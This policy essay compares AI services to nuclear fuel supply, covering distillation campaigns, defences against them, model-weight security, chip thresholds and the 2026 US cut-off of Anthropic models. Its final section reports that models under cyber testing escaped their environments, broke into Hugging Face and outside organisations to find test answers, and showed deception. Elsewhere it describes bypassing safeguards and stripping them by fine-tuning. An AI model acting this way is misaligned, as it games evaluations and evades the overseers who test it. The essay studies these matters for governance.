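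On his assumptions, Alibaba's later campaign alone would have produced 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. This weakens the argument from volume, but his point about reinforcement learning still holds. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the material in three generations of its Qwen models. It is unknown how good those models would have been without it.

### What a set of answers costs

Suppose a developer wants Claude Opus 4.8 to generate a set of teaching examples as large as Olmo 3's. In mid-2026 the model cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.8 is its most honest AI model yet*.

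| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 20 billion tokens at $25 per million | $500,000 |
| Questions of equal length | 20 billion tokens at $5 per million | $100,000 |
| Training a student with 32 billion parameters | About 2,700 chip-hours at an assumed $3 each | $8,000 |
| Total for the student | | About $608,000 |
| Training the most expensive model of 2025 | Estimate by Abecassis and colleagues | About $500 million |

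The chip-hour figure uses a standard rule that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For 32 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, that gives 3.8 × 10²¹ operations, and a leading chip of recent years performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ a second.

The student costs about one eight-hundredth as much as the teacher, but this comparison makes distillation look better than it is. The $500 million is an estimate for the industry's largest run, and Opus 4.8 may have cost more or less. Somebody also had to pay for the student's starting model, even if the developer downloaded it free. The table omits the cost of engineers and failed attempts, and the student would still be worse than its teacher in many ways. At list price, a developer would pay $38 million to $94 million for as many answers as Alibaba apparently collected.

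DeepSeek has quoted a training cost of $5.6 million, but the NSA, CISA and FBI call that figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation.

A competitor cannot lawfully buy a model's answers to train its own, because the providers' terms forbid it. For those who do so anyway, the price is falling fast. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has dropped between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A state willing to train on answers from a model at last year's level could therefore do so for much less than it would have cost then.

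### How outputs differ from reactor fuel

Reactor fuel carries stored enrichment work but teaches nobody to build a centrifuge, and inspectors can count it until the reactor uses it up.

An AI output is harder to keep track of than nuclear material. A customer can use it, keep it, copy it at no cost and sell it to someone else. The provider knows how many answers it sent, but not how many copies exist or who is training on them. An honest customer can even supply training data for a student model without knowing it, because some resellers save their users' conversations and sell them. Copying also leaves nothing missing, so the kind of accounting that can reveal material diverted from a nuclear plant would not detect it.

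AI outputs also have no threshold like the IAEA's figure for one bomb's worth of uranium. The s1 student model needed 1,000 worked solutions to improve at mathematics, and Alibaba took about 150,000 times as many exchanges.

Outputs do resemble fuel in one respect. They are little use for making a new model unless the recipient also has chips, a starting model and engineers who can train it. Anthropic argues that export controls on chips therefore limit distillation as well. Lambert points out that getting around a ban on access to a model is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips, which makes distillation a way to stretch a small supply of them. Both claims can be true. The small student model in the example needed 2,700 chip-hours, or less than two days on 64 chips, which no inspector could detect. A leading developer's reinforcement learning would be much easier to detect.

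Distillation also leaves the student's owner partly dependent on the teacher. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Old answers lose value as models improve, so an imitator has to keep collecting new ones, just as a power station needs fresh fuel. The student need not always trail its teacher, though. Lambert notes that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was at one point ahead of the larger Opus, partly because the company had distilled Opus into it so well.

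### Which outputs give away most

A supplier could limit the risk by choosing which kinds of output to share. The evidence suggests roughly this order, from least to most revealing:

| Output | Example | What a recipient could learn to build |
|---|---|---|
| Finished results | A weather forecast or a possible new drug | Very little, because the result does not explain how the model found it |
| Narrow tools | A program that only checks X-rays | A cheap copy of that one skill |
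| General answers | A chatbot's replies or everyday software | A weaker all-purpose model |
| Visible reasoning | The full working behind each answer | A model with much of the teacher's skill at solving problems |
| Help with building AI | Training code, test environments or research | Better models of its own, even after access ends |

The order is a judgement, and a large volume of outputs can change it. One translated letter passes on almost nothing, but ten million translations are good training data for a translation model. The top and bottom of the list are easier to defend. The world laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed would at first release only scientific discoveries, which makes it the safest of the earlier plans in this respect. A general hosted service passes on more, so its users have slightly more than the "none" that the IAEA's scale suggests.

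Help with building AI comes last because it improves the recipient's methods as well as its model. Alibaba used Claude to develop training environments and research new model designs. Zhipu had it write tasks and filter data, and SenseTime had it write the distillation software. This help was closer to the advice German engineers gave Iraq than to a delivery of fuel. It also remains useful when a newer teacher model is released.

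### Defences and what they cost honest users

Providers can check who their customers are. Anthropic sometimes asks customers to prove their identity when it sees signs of reselling or of use from a country it does not serve, and bans those who fail. This shuts out ordinary people in those countries along with the companies the rule targets. Identity checks also work less well against campaigns that use stolen accounts, and blocking such an account may harm its real owner.

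Limits on the number of requests have a similar weakness. At the campaign's peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A busy software company could easily send that many, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also hurt honest firms. Anthropic instead imposes stricter limits on accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning.

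Hiding the reasoning works better, judging by the SWE-bench scores, but it does not stop distillation. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that student models trained on commercial models' summaries still gained a noticeable amount. Hiding the reasoning also prevents users from seeing how the model reached its answer, which matters in medicine or law. For its newer models, Anthropic has also stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which forced some developers to update their software.

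A provider can also alter the answers so that they teach less. In the method that Allouah and colleagues analyse, v measures how useful an answer y to a question x would be to a student, and the provider makes the most useful answers less likely:

q(released) ∝ q(original) × e^(−λv)

A larger λ gives more protection but moves the answers further from what the model would normally have written. The student's developer can respond by giving more weight to the most instructive answers that remain. Earlier tests ignored this response. When Allouah and colleagues included it, students trained on answers altered by the best existing defences scored roughly 50% higher than those tests had suggested. Altering the answers also took more computing. On one set of school mathematics problems, the strongest existing defence took about 2.9 times the teacher's normal running time, and one designed by Allouah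 and colleagues took 1.6 times.

Altering a model's outputs and limiting the number of queries depend on each other as defenses. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), student models recovered most of the lost performance when they could make more queries, at least where the alterations were mild. Stronger alterations withstand extra queries better but make the service worse for everyone who receives the altered outputs.

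The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their answers, but only for suspected distillers. This spares most customers, but an honest one who falls under suspicion gets worse answers without knowing it. In June 2026 Anthropic similarly made its Fable 5 model give less effective help to people developing leading AI models, without telling them. Lambert called the loss of access "appalling", according to Fortune (2026), and even safety researchers who usually side with the company objected. Anthropic apologised within days and promised to make the limits visible (Willison, 2026), but it did not drop them.

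Blocking suspicious requests openly is fairer. Anthropic puts the error rate of its detector below 0.1%, but that could still mean wrongly blocking up to 1,000 of every million honest requests. Since 24 September 2026, the company has charged customers for blocked requests, including those it blocked by mistake.

Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that, together, these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. The company says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, so a competitor that does nothing has a financial advantage. Some of the campaigns may also have moved elsewhere. When Fable 5's safeguards frustrated Zhipu's attempt to copy its hacking skills, Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. To make their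 defences last, AI providers would need common rules like those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

A government that received AI under an agreement would be easier to identify than an anonymous account, but secretly altered answers would be a bigger problem for it. It could not rely on the service for its hospitals or armed forces if the supplier might be weakening the answers on suspicion. The supplier would do better to state in the contract which uses it blocks, how much the customer may ask for and whether the model's reasoning is visible. Those limits would make the service less useful, but the customer could plan around them.

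## Protecting model weights and know-how in a shared AI project

A supplier can limit how much others can learn from its model's answers, but those limits are useless if someone copies the model itself or hires away the people who built it. A shared project makes both easier because more countries host the machines and more employers handle the secrets.

### A stolen copy works at once

A single European centrifuge delivers at most 100 SWU a year, so someone who stole one would need more than fifty years to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. To go faster, the thief would have to learn how to make more centrifuges and build a factory.

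A stolen model is a complete working copy. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND Corporation report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a thief with suitable chips can use it without doing any research. The owner may never discover the theft, according to SecurityWeek.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit connection could send it in about four and a half hours. The model's answers are much smaller than its weights, so the owner can protect the weights by limiting how fast data can leave over the network. At 100 kilobytes a second, stealing the weights would take about 230 days, while the service could still answer several hundred users at once. A popular service would need a much higher limit, and no network limit would stop a thief from carrying the weights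 out on a drive.

### Five levels of security

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels for model weights, each matched to a stronger attacker than the last. They considered 38 methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
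|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate, or a disloyal employee | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

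In 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached SL3. Developers do not publish their levels, so the evidence for 2026 is indirect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers might already follow the practices of the lowest two levels for protecting know-how, and could probably start on the third. *Security*, an undated talk on the FAR.AI website, describes weights that were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which SL2 forbids.

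If these accounts are right, the leading companies are around SL2 or SL3. A joint project between governments would attract the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

### Running a model in a partner's country

A partner might want the model on its own territory, for privacy or to reduce its dependence on foreign data centres. The supplier could send the weights in a form that only sealed hardware can use, much as Urenco's supplier delivers sealed centrifuges. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends hardware controls of this kind as an alternative to refusing access. The process would work roughly like this:

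1. The supplier encrypts the weights, ships them and keeps the key.
2. The partner's processors and AI chips start in a protected mode, which keeps the data centre's operators out of the memory that the model will use.
3. The hardware sends the supplier a report of the software it is running, signed with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. This is called remote attestation.
4. The supplier checks the signature and the software, then sends the key to the protected memory.
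5. The chips decrypt the weights and answer the partner's requests. The key expires after a set time, and the machine has to pass the check again to get a new one.

The main parts already exist. Nvidia has offered a protected mode since its H100 chip, and cloud companies sell remote attestation to customers who don't want to trust the companies' staff. These products mainly defend against hostile software and curious administrators.

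A government that controls the building can attack the hardware directly. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue showed how to do this with equipment costing less than $1,000. They recorded the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered secret keys from the protected modes of Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with such keys can forge the attestation report, and the supplier may then send its decryption key to an unprotected machine. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against such physical attacks.

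No public test appears to have shown that sealed hosting can withstand an attack by a state that holds the machines. For their fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise against trusting general-purpose hardware at critical points.

Sealed hosting also has to be more secure than a sealed centrifuge, because a state that extracted the weights from one machine could copy them without limit, and expiring keys would no longer stop it from using them. A state that opened a centrifuge would still have to manufacture thousands of precise parts to copy it. The supplier could station its own staff beside the machines, as the centrifuge maker does in New Mexico, or send only older models whose loss it could accept.

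### What people take with them

Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, advised by twenty experts, listed 44 ways to steal know-how. The experts were most worried about spies and careless talk. They also thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees.

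Some of the most valuable ideas in AI are very short. The experts said that the key idea behind the transformer, the design that most language models use, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Centrifuge know-how was harder to leak because so much of it came only from practice.

Unlike a stolen model, a stolen idea produces nothing by itself, but a developer with enough chips, data and engineers can apply it to every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had obtained this technique early could have improved all its later models.

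The history of that technique is also one example of how freely people and ideas have moved in AI. Six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the core method in 2017. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later helped found Anthropic. A third, Jan Leike, has worked for all three companies. Such moves are usually legal. California, home to several leading developers, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

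Taking a company's files is illegal. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account while working with companies in China. The conviction may deter others from copying files, but it does not affect engineers who change jobs and remember what worked.

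Competitors can also learn from a finished product. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, with its weights and a paper on the method.

Leading developers now guard their methods closely. When the research group METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove information that could help other developers. An international AI inspector would face the same difficulty as inspectors in centrifuge halls.

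Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend dividing the knowledge so that no one person has all of it. Urenco did something similar in 1993 when it put design, manufacture and research in different countries. An AI project could also divide its work by country, but AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. At the highest level of security, staff might have to live on site, give up remote work and accept limits on travel. The experts broadly agreed that such measures protect secrets but have serious drawbacks, and disagreed about whether the protection justifies them.

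### How openly released models limit what a project can withhold

The best openly released models trail the leading closed ones by some months. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than two million of them by 2025, and people can run the smaller ones on consumer hardware, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Someone who can retrain a model can easily remove its safeguards. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of one of its models with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The attack also worked on an open model.

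A closed project can therefore protect only its lead over open models. If open models are six months behind, perfect security delays everyone else by about six months. Enrichment has no equivalent, because nobody gives away older centrifuge technology.

A delay of a few months can still be valuable. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, for example, its owners can use that time to fix the flaws it finds. The delay could also grow if companies stopped publishing their weights, which they might do if the models became too dangerous or too profitable to give away.

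Open models also weaken the project's bargaining position, because a country will not accept inspections and give up its own AI research in return for a service only slightly better than a model it can download for free.

### What better algorithms mean for chip controls

Many plans for governing AI accept that methods and weights will leak, and rely instead on controlling chips, which a rival that learned the methods would still lack. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that chips are easier to control because they are physical objects, whereas people can easily share data, algorithms and trained models.

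New figures from Anthropic weaken this argument. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have been the main source of recent gains in capability. Kaplan adds that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Governments have often used 10²⁶ as the threshold for closer scrutiny.

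Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that this threshold can miss capable models and that the company has recommended 10²⁵ FLOPs since June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The European Union's AI Act already uses the lower figure.

A fixed threshold becomes less useful every year. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations requires this much after t years:

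C(t) = 10²⁶ / gᵗ

About 32,000 chips, each running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could complete the original training in 90 days. Published estimates of g differ widely. Research on 2012 to 2023 found a threefold yearly fall, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts it at about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the models trained with the least compute catch up with earlier ones, and finds a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall.

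| Yearly fall in computing needed | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10,700 | 3,600 |
| 6 times | 5,400 | 890 |
| 16 times | 2,000 | 130 |
| 60 times | 540 | 9 |

The trend probably can't continue as far as the bottom row shows. Some of the catching up may also come from distillation, which requires someone else to have already trained a better model.

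Even the sixfold rate is a problem for inspectors. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, roughly the number the table gives for matching a year-old model.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, called Anthropic's figures bad news for international agreements that depend on checking computing power. One proposal, Plan A, would publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Another LessWrong user replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

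Chips still matter for staying ahead. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements work better in large training runs than in small ones. A rival with few chips would therefore gain less from stealing these improvements. Although DeepSeek's training runs were cheap, analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

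Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45. With the same staff and a tenth of the research chips, a developer would advance at about 35% of the speed. The exponents are assumptions, but the model suggests that a rival could not keep up with a leading developer just by hiring away its engineers.

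Chip controls are therefore better at preserving a lead than at permanently denying others a given capability. An agreement that aimed for permanent denial would have to keep lowering its threshold, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters.

### Which Almelo rules would carry over

Article III of the Treaty of Almelo, in the UK Government's text, requires the partners to tell one another about technical developments that could significantly affect their business, and Article II lets the Joint Committee decide what to do about them. An AI treaty could similarly require members to report any method that sharply cuts the cost of training, so that they could adjust their thresholds early.

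Common classification would carry over well to weights and documents. Annex II requires every partner to meet agreed minimum standards, and the committee can demand reports from the national security agencies at any time. An AI project could adopt SL4 as its minimum, but would have to enforce it at every site, because weights stolen from the least secure site would be as useful as weights stolen from any other. Classification suits ideas less well, since an outsider may discover the same method and publish it within months.

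Almelo's partners relied on people to check each visitor's or employee's permission, and in Khan's case nobody asked for the consent that the rules required. A computer system can keep a file locked until the required consent is on record, but vetting is still useful because the system cannot stop an authorised person from describing the contents to someone else.

Software could make unanimous consent to transfers harder to evade than it was in 1970. The partners could split the decryption key so that each government holds one part and nobody can move the model to a new country without every part. Keeping an existing service running should not require every part, because one member could then shut it down for the rest. The split key would not protect unencrypted copies.

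The duties that bind a partner after it withdraws would be the hardest part of the Urenco model to apply to AI. Under the Treaty of Almelo, a partner that leaves is still bound by its commitments to secrecy and peaceful use, and any centrifuges it keeps eventually wear out. A former partner in an AI project could use copied weights indefinitely, and the other members could not prove that it had deleted every copy. They would be safer if no member ever held an unencrypted copy outside the jointly controlled sites, and if the founding agreement let them stop renewing a departing member's decryption keys.

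## Guaranteed access to AI that others control

Expiring keys protect a supplier against a partner that turns hostile, but they also let the supplier cut off a customer that has done nothing wrong. A government can also stop a hosted service quickly. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models from users worldwide in a single evening.

### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company therefore gave them only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so the recipients could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was about to join.

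| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic opens the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, with a model called Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreigners from both new models, and Anthropic turns them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
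| 30 June | The government lifts the order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 10 September | The EU confirms that ENISA has Mythos 5 |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order to suspend access, which covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so Americans lost access too. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

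The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some of its own older ones, could do the same. It had an obvious commercial interest in that finding, but it also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. According to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after reviewing the security concerns.

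European officials objected to how the order treated allies. On 14 June the European Commission warned that such controls should not discriminate against partners, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that Europe was "not a security risk" and that the episode showed that it needed technological sovereignty, as Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported.

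Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that ENISA and NATO gained access to Mythos 5 on 2 June and lost it ten days later. The dates don't fit, because Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 until 9 June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) offered the new partners Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. According to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), an EU spokesman announced ENISA's access to Mythos 5 only in September, after negotiations.

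European users of Fable 5 lost a service for 19 days. ENISA, by contrast, seems to have waited longer for a model it had been expecting. It waited another ten weeks after the order ended, and by then Anthropic had a version 5.1, which remained closed for the time being, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

### Why the next order could be worse for foreigners

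A country that has agreed not to build advanced AI would have no system of its own to use if a foreign supplier cut it off. It would have to wait, find another supplier or use an older model. It would also have little bargaining power, since training a replacement would take it years. It would therefore want some assurance of supply before agreeing.

The June order was fairly mild in that Anthropic had to turn the models off for everyone, which gave the government's own citizens a reason to want them back. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written for clients, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Once providers have such controls, a government can cut off foreigners with much less disruption at home. The partial reopening of 26 June already worked this way, since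 American organisations got Mythos 5 back while international partners were still waiting.

Before NATO's July summit in Ankara, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described European allies' frustration that the US government decided which of them could use the most capable hacking models.

### What a fuel bank for AI could contain

An AI version of the IAEA's LEU Bank could combine four measures, most of which are inferences from the nuclear case.

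| Measure | What the customer would get | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in escrow | A copy of the model, which a third party releases if the supplier stops serving for political reasons | Inferred from the LEU Bank; Belfield proposed licensed copies, but for everyday use |
| Reserved computing capacity | Chips on which to run that copy | Inferred; Dennis and colleagues discussed sharing computing, but for building AI |
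| Several suppliers | A second service, already set up | Existing practice |
| A duty to keep serving | A promise from the supplier's government | Inferred from Britain's Nuclear Fuel Assurance |

All four would have to work much faster than the LEU Bank. A reactor can keep running for months while its owner applies for uranium, but the June 2026 interruption might have ended before the IAEA's director general finished considering an application. An AI guarantee would need the second service or the stored model ready in advance, and a rule that lets the customer switch to it without anyone's approval.

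#### A stored model

Companies already use escrow for ordinary software. A third party holds the source code and gives it to the customer if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. For AI, the third party would have to be outside the supplier's country. Otherwise, a government that ordered the supplier to cut off access could also forbid the release.

Stored uranium is as useful after five years as on the day it arrived. A stored AI model also keeps working, but newer models overtake it within months, as version 5.1 overtook the model ENISA had just received. This matters a great deal for cyber defence, where attackers may be using a newer one, but little for translating documents or answering patients' routine questions. To keep the stored model up to date, the supplier would have to deposit each new version, and a supplier that expected a dispute could quietly stop doing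 so.

The supplier would have a better reason to refuse, because releasing weights, unlike releasing fuel, transfers some capability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and some of Fable 5's safeguards are separate programs that screen requests. A country holding the weights could leave those programs out and retrain the model to stop refusing. Depositing the public model could therefore give that country most of the restricted one. Sealed hosting would make this harder but probably could not stop a determined state.

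A reasonable compromise would be for the supplier to deposit an older model whose release it could tolerate. The customer could keep its hospitals and offices running on that model but would still lose its best cyber defences.

#### Chips to run it on

Suppose a million people in essential services each use 20,000 tokens a day from a model with a trillion weights. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second can handle about 200 tokens a second. The average load is then:

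(1,000,000 × 20,000) ÷ 86,400 ÷ 200 ≈ 1,200 chips

At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $35 million. Serving peak demand would require more chips, while a model that uses only some of its weights for each token would require fewer. Most governments could afford the chips in either case.

Those chips could also train a model. In 90 days they could perform about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If the computing needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, that would be enough to match a model trained two years earlier with 10²⁶ operations, provided the country knew the more efficient methods. A reserve on the customer's territory would therefore need inspectors to check that it was idle or running only the deposited model. A reserve in the supplier's territory would be safer for the supplier, but an order cutting off the customer's access could also shut down the reserve.

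#### More than one supplier

ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, before it received Mythos 5. In November OpenAI also gave NATO its most advanced cybersecurity model, according to *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026). A second supplier would have helped in June, because the order named only Anthropic's models.

A second supplier would help much less against a broader order, since both companies are American. Suppose each company has a 10% chance of failing a customer in a given year for its own reasons, and the US government has a 5% chance of stopping all American companies from supplying that customer. A customer with two American suppliers would then have about a 6% chance of losing both that year. A third American supplier would lower the chance of losing all of them only to about 5%. If the customer instead had two suppliers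 under different governments that acted independently, and each supplier had the same risks, the chance of losing both would be about 2%.

Few governments have such a choice. The main alternatives to American models are Chinese, and a NATO member would hesitate to trust a Chinese service with its defences. Openly released weights are a more dependable backup, because nobody can switch off a copy a country has already downloaded. They may also be good enough for some of the work. In Anthropic's tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws that Fable 5 found for Amazon's researchers.

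#### A promise from the supplier's government

A contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the company had to obey the government's order. A guarantee of access has to come from the government that can issue such orders. Britain's Nuclear Fuel Assurance is a model for this, but a guarantee for AI would need narrower exceptions.

An AI treaty would still need some safety exception. A supplier that discovers a dangerous fault in a model should be able to withdraw it quickly, and sensible customers would agree. But a government could claim to have found such a fault in order to pressure a customer. In June even the company did not know exactly what the government was worried about.

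An agreed test of severity would narrow the exception. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a method of bypassing safeguards on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The companies designed the test for their own use, but a treaty could adopt a similar one. The treaty could let a supplier suspend access immediately for a few days, and require a joint technical panel to confirm the score before the supplier could extend the suspension. According to Anthropic, the method in Amazon's report would have scored low on the first point.

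The treaty could also require the supplier to keep an older model running during any suspension. Anthropic's customers had this protection in June, though nobody had promised it to them.

### Access without a say over safety

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that even with dependable access, a country like Sweden would rely on models whose training and testing it could not influence. Events in July gave it reason to care how developers train and test their models. Models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to the test. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet and broken into outside organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also saw alarming behaviour from Mythos 5 during cyber testing.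 The institute said it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

This problem doesn't matter for a fuel bank because enriched uranium is a standard product that buyers can test against a specification. The buyer of an AI service can't fully check what it is getting, and guaranteed access to Mythos 5 would have come with the model's faults.

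Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey therefore want mid-sized countries to build models together, starting with a small group. Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, and other countries could contribute more chips or specialised data. They think a developer owned by democratic states might put trustworthiness ahead of winning a race, but they concede that a partnership would not favour safety by default.

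They are right that buying access gives a customer little control over training. Their examples are weaker support for building AI jointly. A European partnership would decide how to test its own models, but the tests that went wrong in July took place at American companies, which would continue as before. A new, less experienced developer could also make the same mistakes.

Governments can gain some influence without building a model. After the June order, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and computing capacity for the government's own tests. Much of the American leverage came from legal power over the company, which Sweden doesn't have. But the British institute also lacked that power and still helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Testers can find faults and embarrass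 a company into fixing them, but they can't decide what it trains next, so this influence would meet only part of the objection.

Building is also far more expensive. The Blueprint projects that the largest training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion. Ten countries splitting that equally would each pay $660 million, not counting failed experiments or the next model. A group of rich countries could afford this if it wanted independence badly enough. A country that only wanted protection against a short interruption could buy the 1,200 chips instead.

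The partnership would also spread AI capability to countries that have never trained a leading model. Each member would gain engineers who knew how to train one, and those engineers could leave for other employers. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey see this spread as much of the partnership's appeal, but a supplier that offers access to discourage new developers would see it as a failure. Countries that could plausibly build a model together would still get better terms of access from a supplier that wanted to stop them from doing so.

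### What each side could fairly ask

A condition on access is easier to defend if it addresses a danger that the access creates, and if the supplier's own citizens must also meet it. Project Glasswing's security requirements pass both tests, since they applied to American and foreign organisations alike. A ban on distillation or on reselling the service would also pass both. A demand for unrelated trade concessions would fail both, and would confirm the suspicion that the supplier wanted leverage.

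Some reasonable conditions would still be hard for a government to accept. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. A defence ministry that used a model on those terms to search its own software for flaws would leave a list of its weaknesses with a company subject to American law. The American government and the customer's government could agree to store those records in the customer's country and let security-cleared inspectors from both sides examine them.

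The customer could ask for written reasons, equal treatment with domestic users and a chance to test new models before depending on them. Anthropic similarly asked its own government for a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts.

The most a supplier could ask of a customer country is a promise not to build advanced AI. The LEU Bank does not require countries to promise to forgo enrichment. An AI agreement could make the promise conditional, so that it lapsed if the supplier suspended service for more than, say, 30 days without the technical panel's approval. The right to start building would be of little use to a country whose AI researchers had all left for other jobs. To make that right credible, the country would have to keep a research team and some chips, and the supplier would have to accept that its customer always had some means to build.
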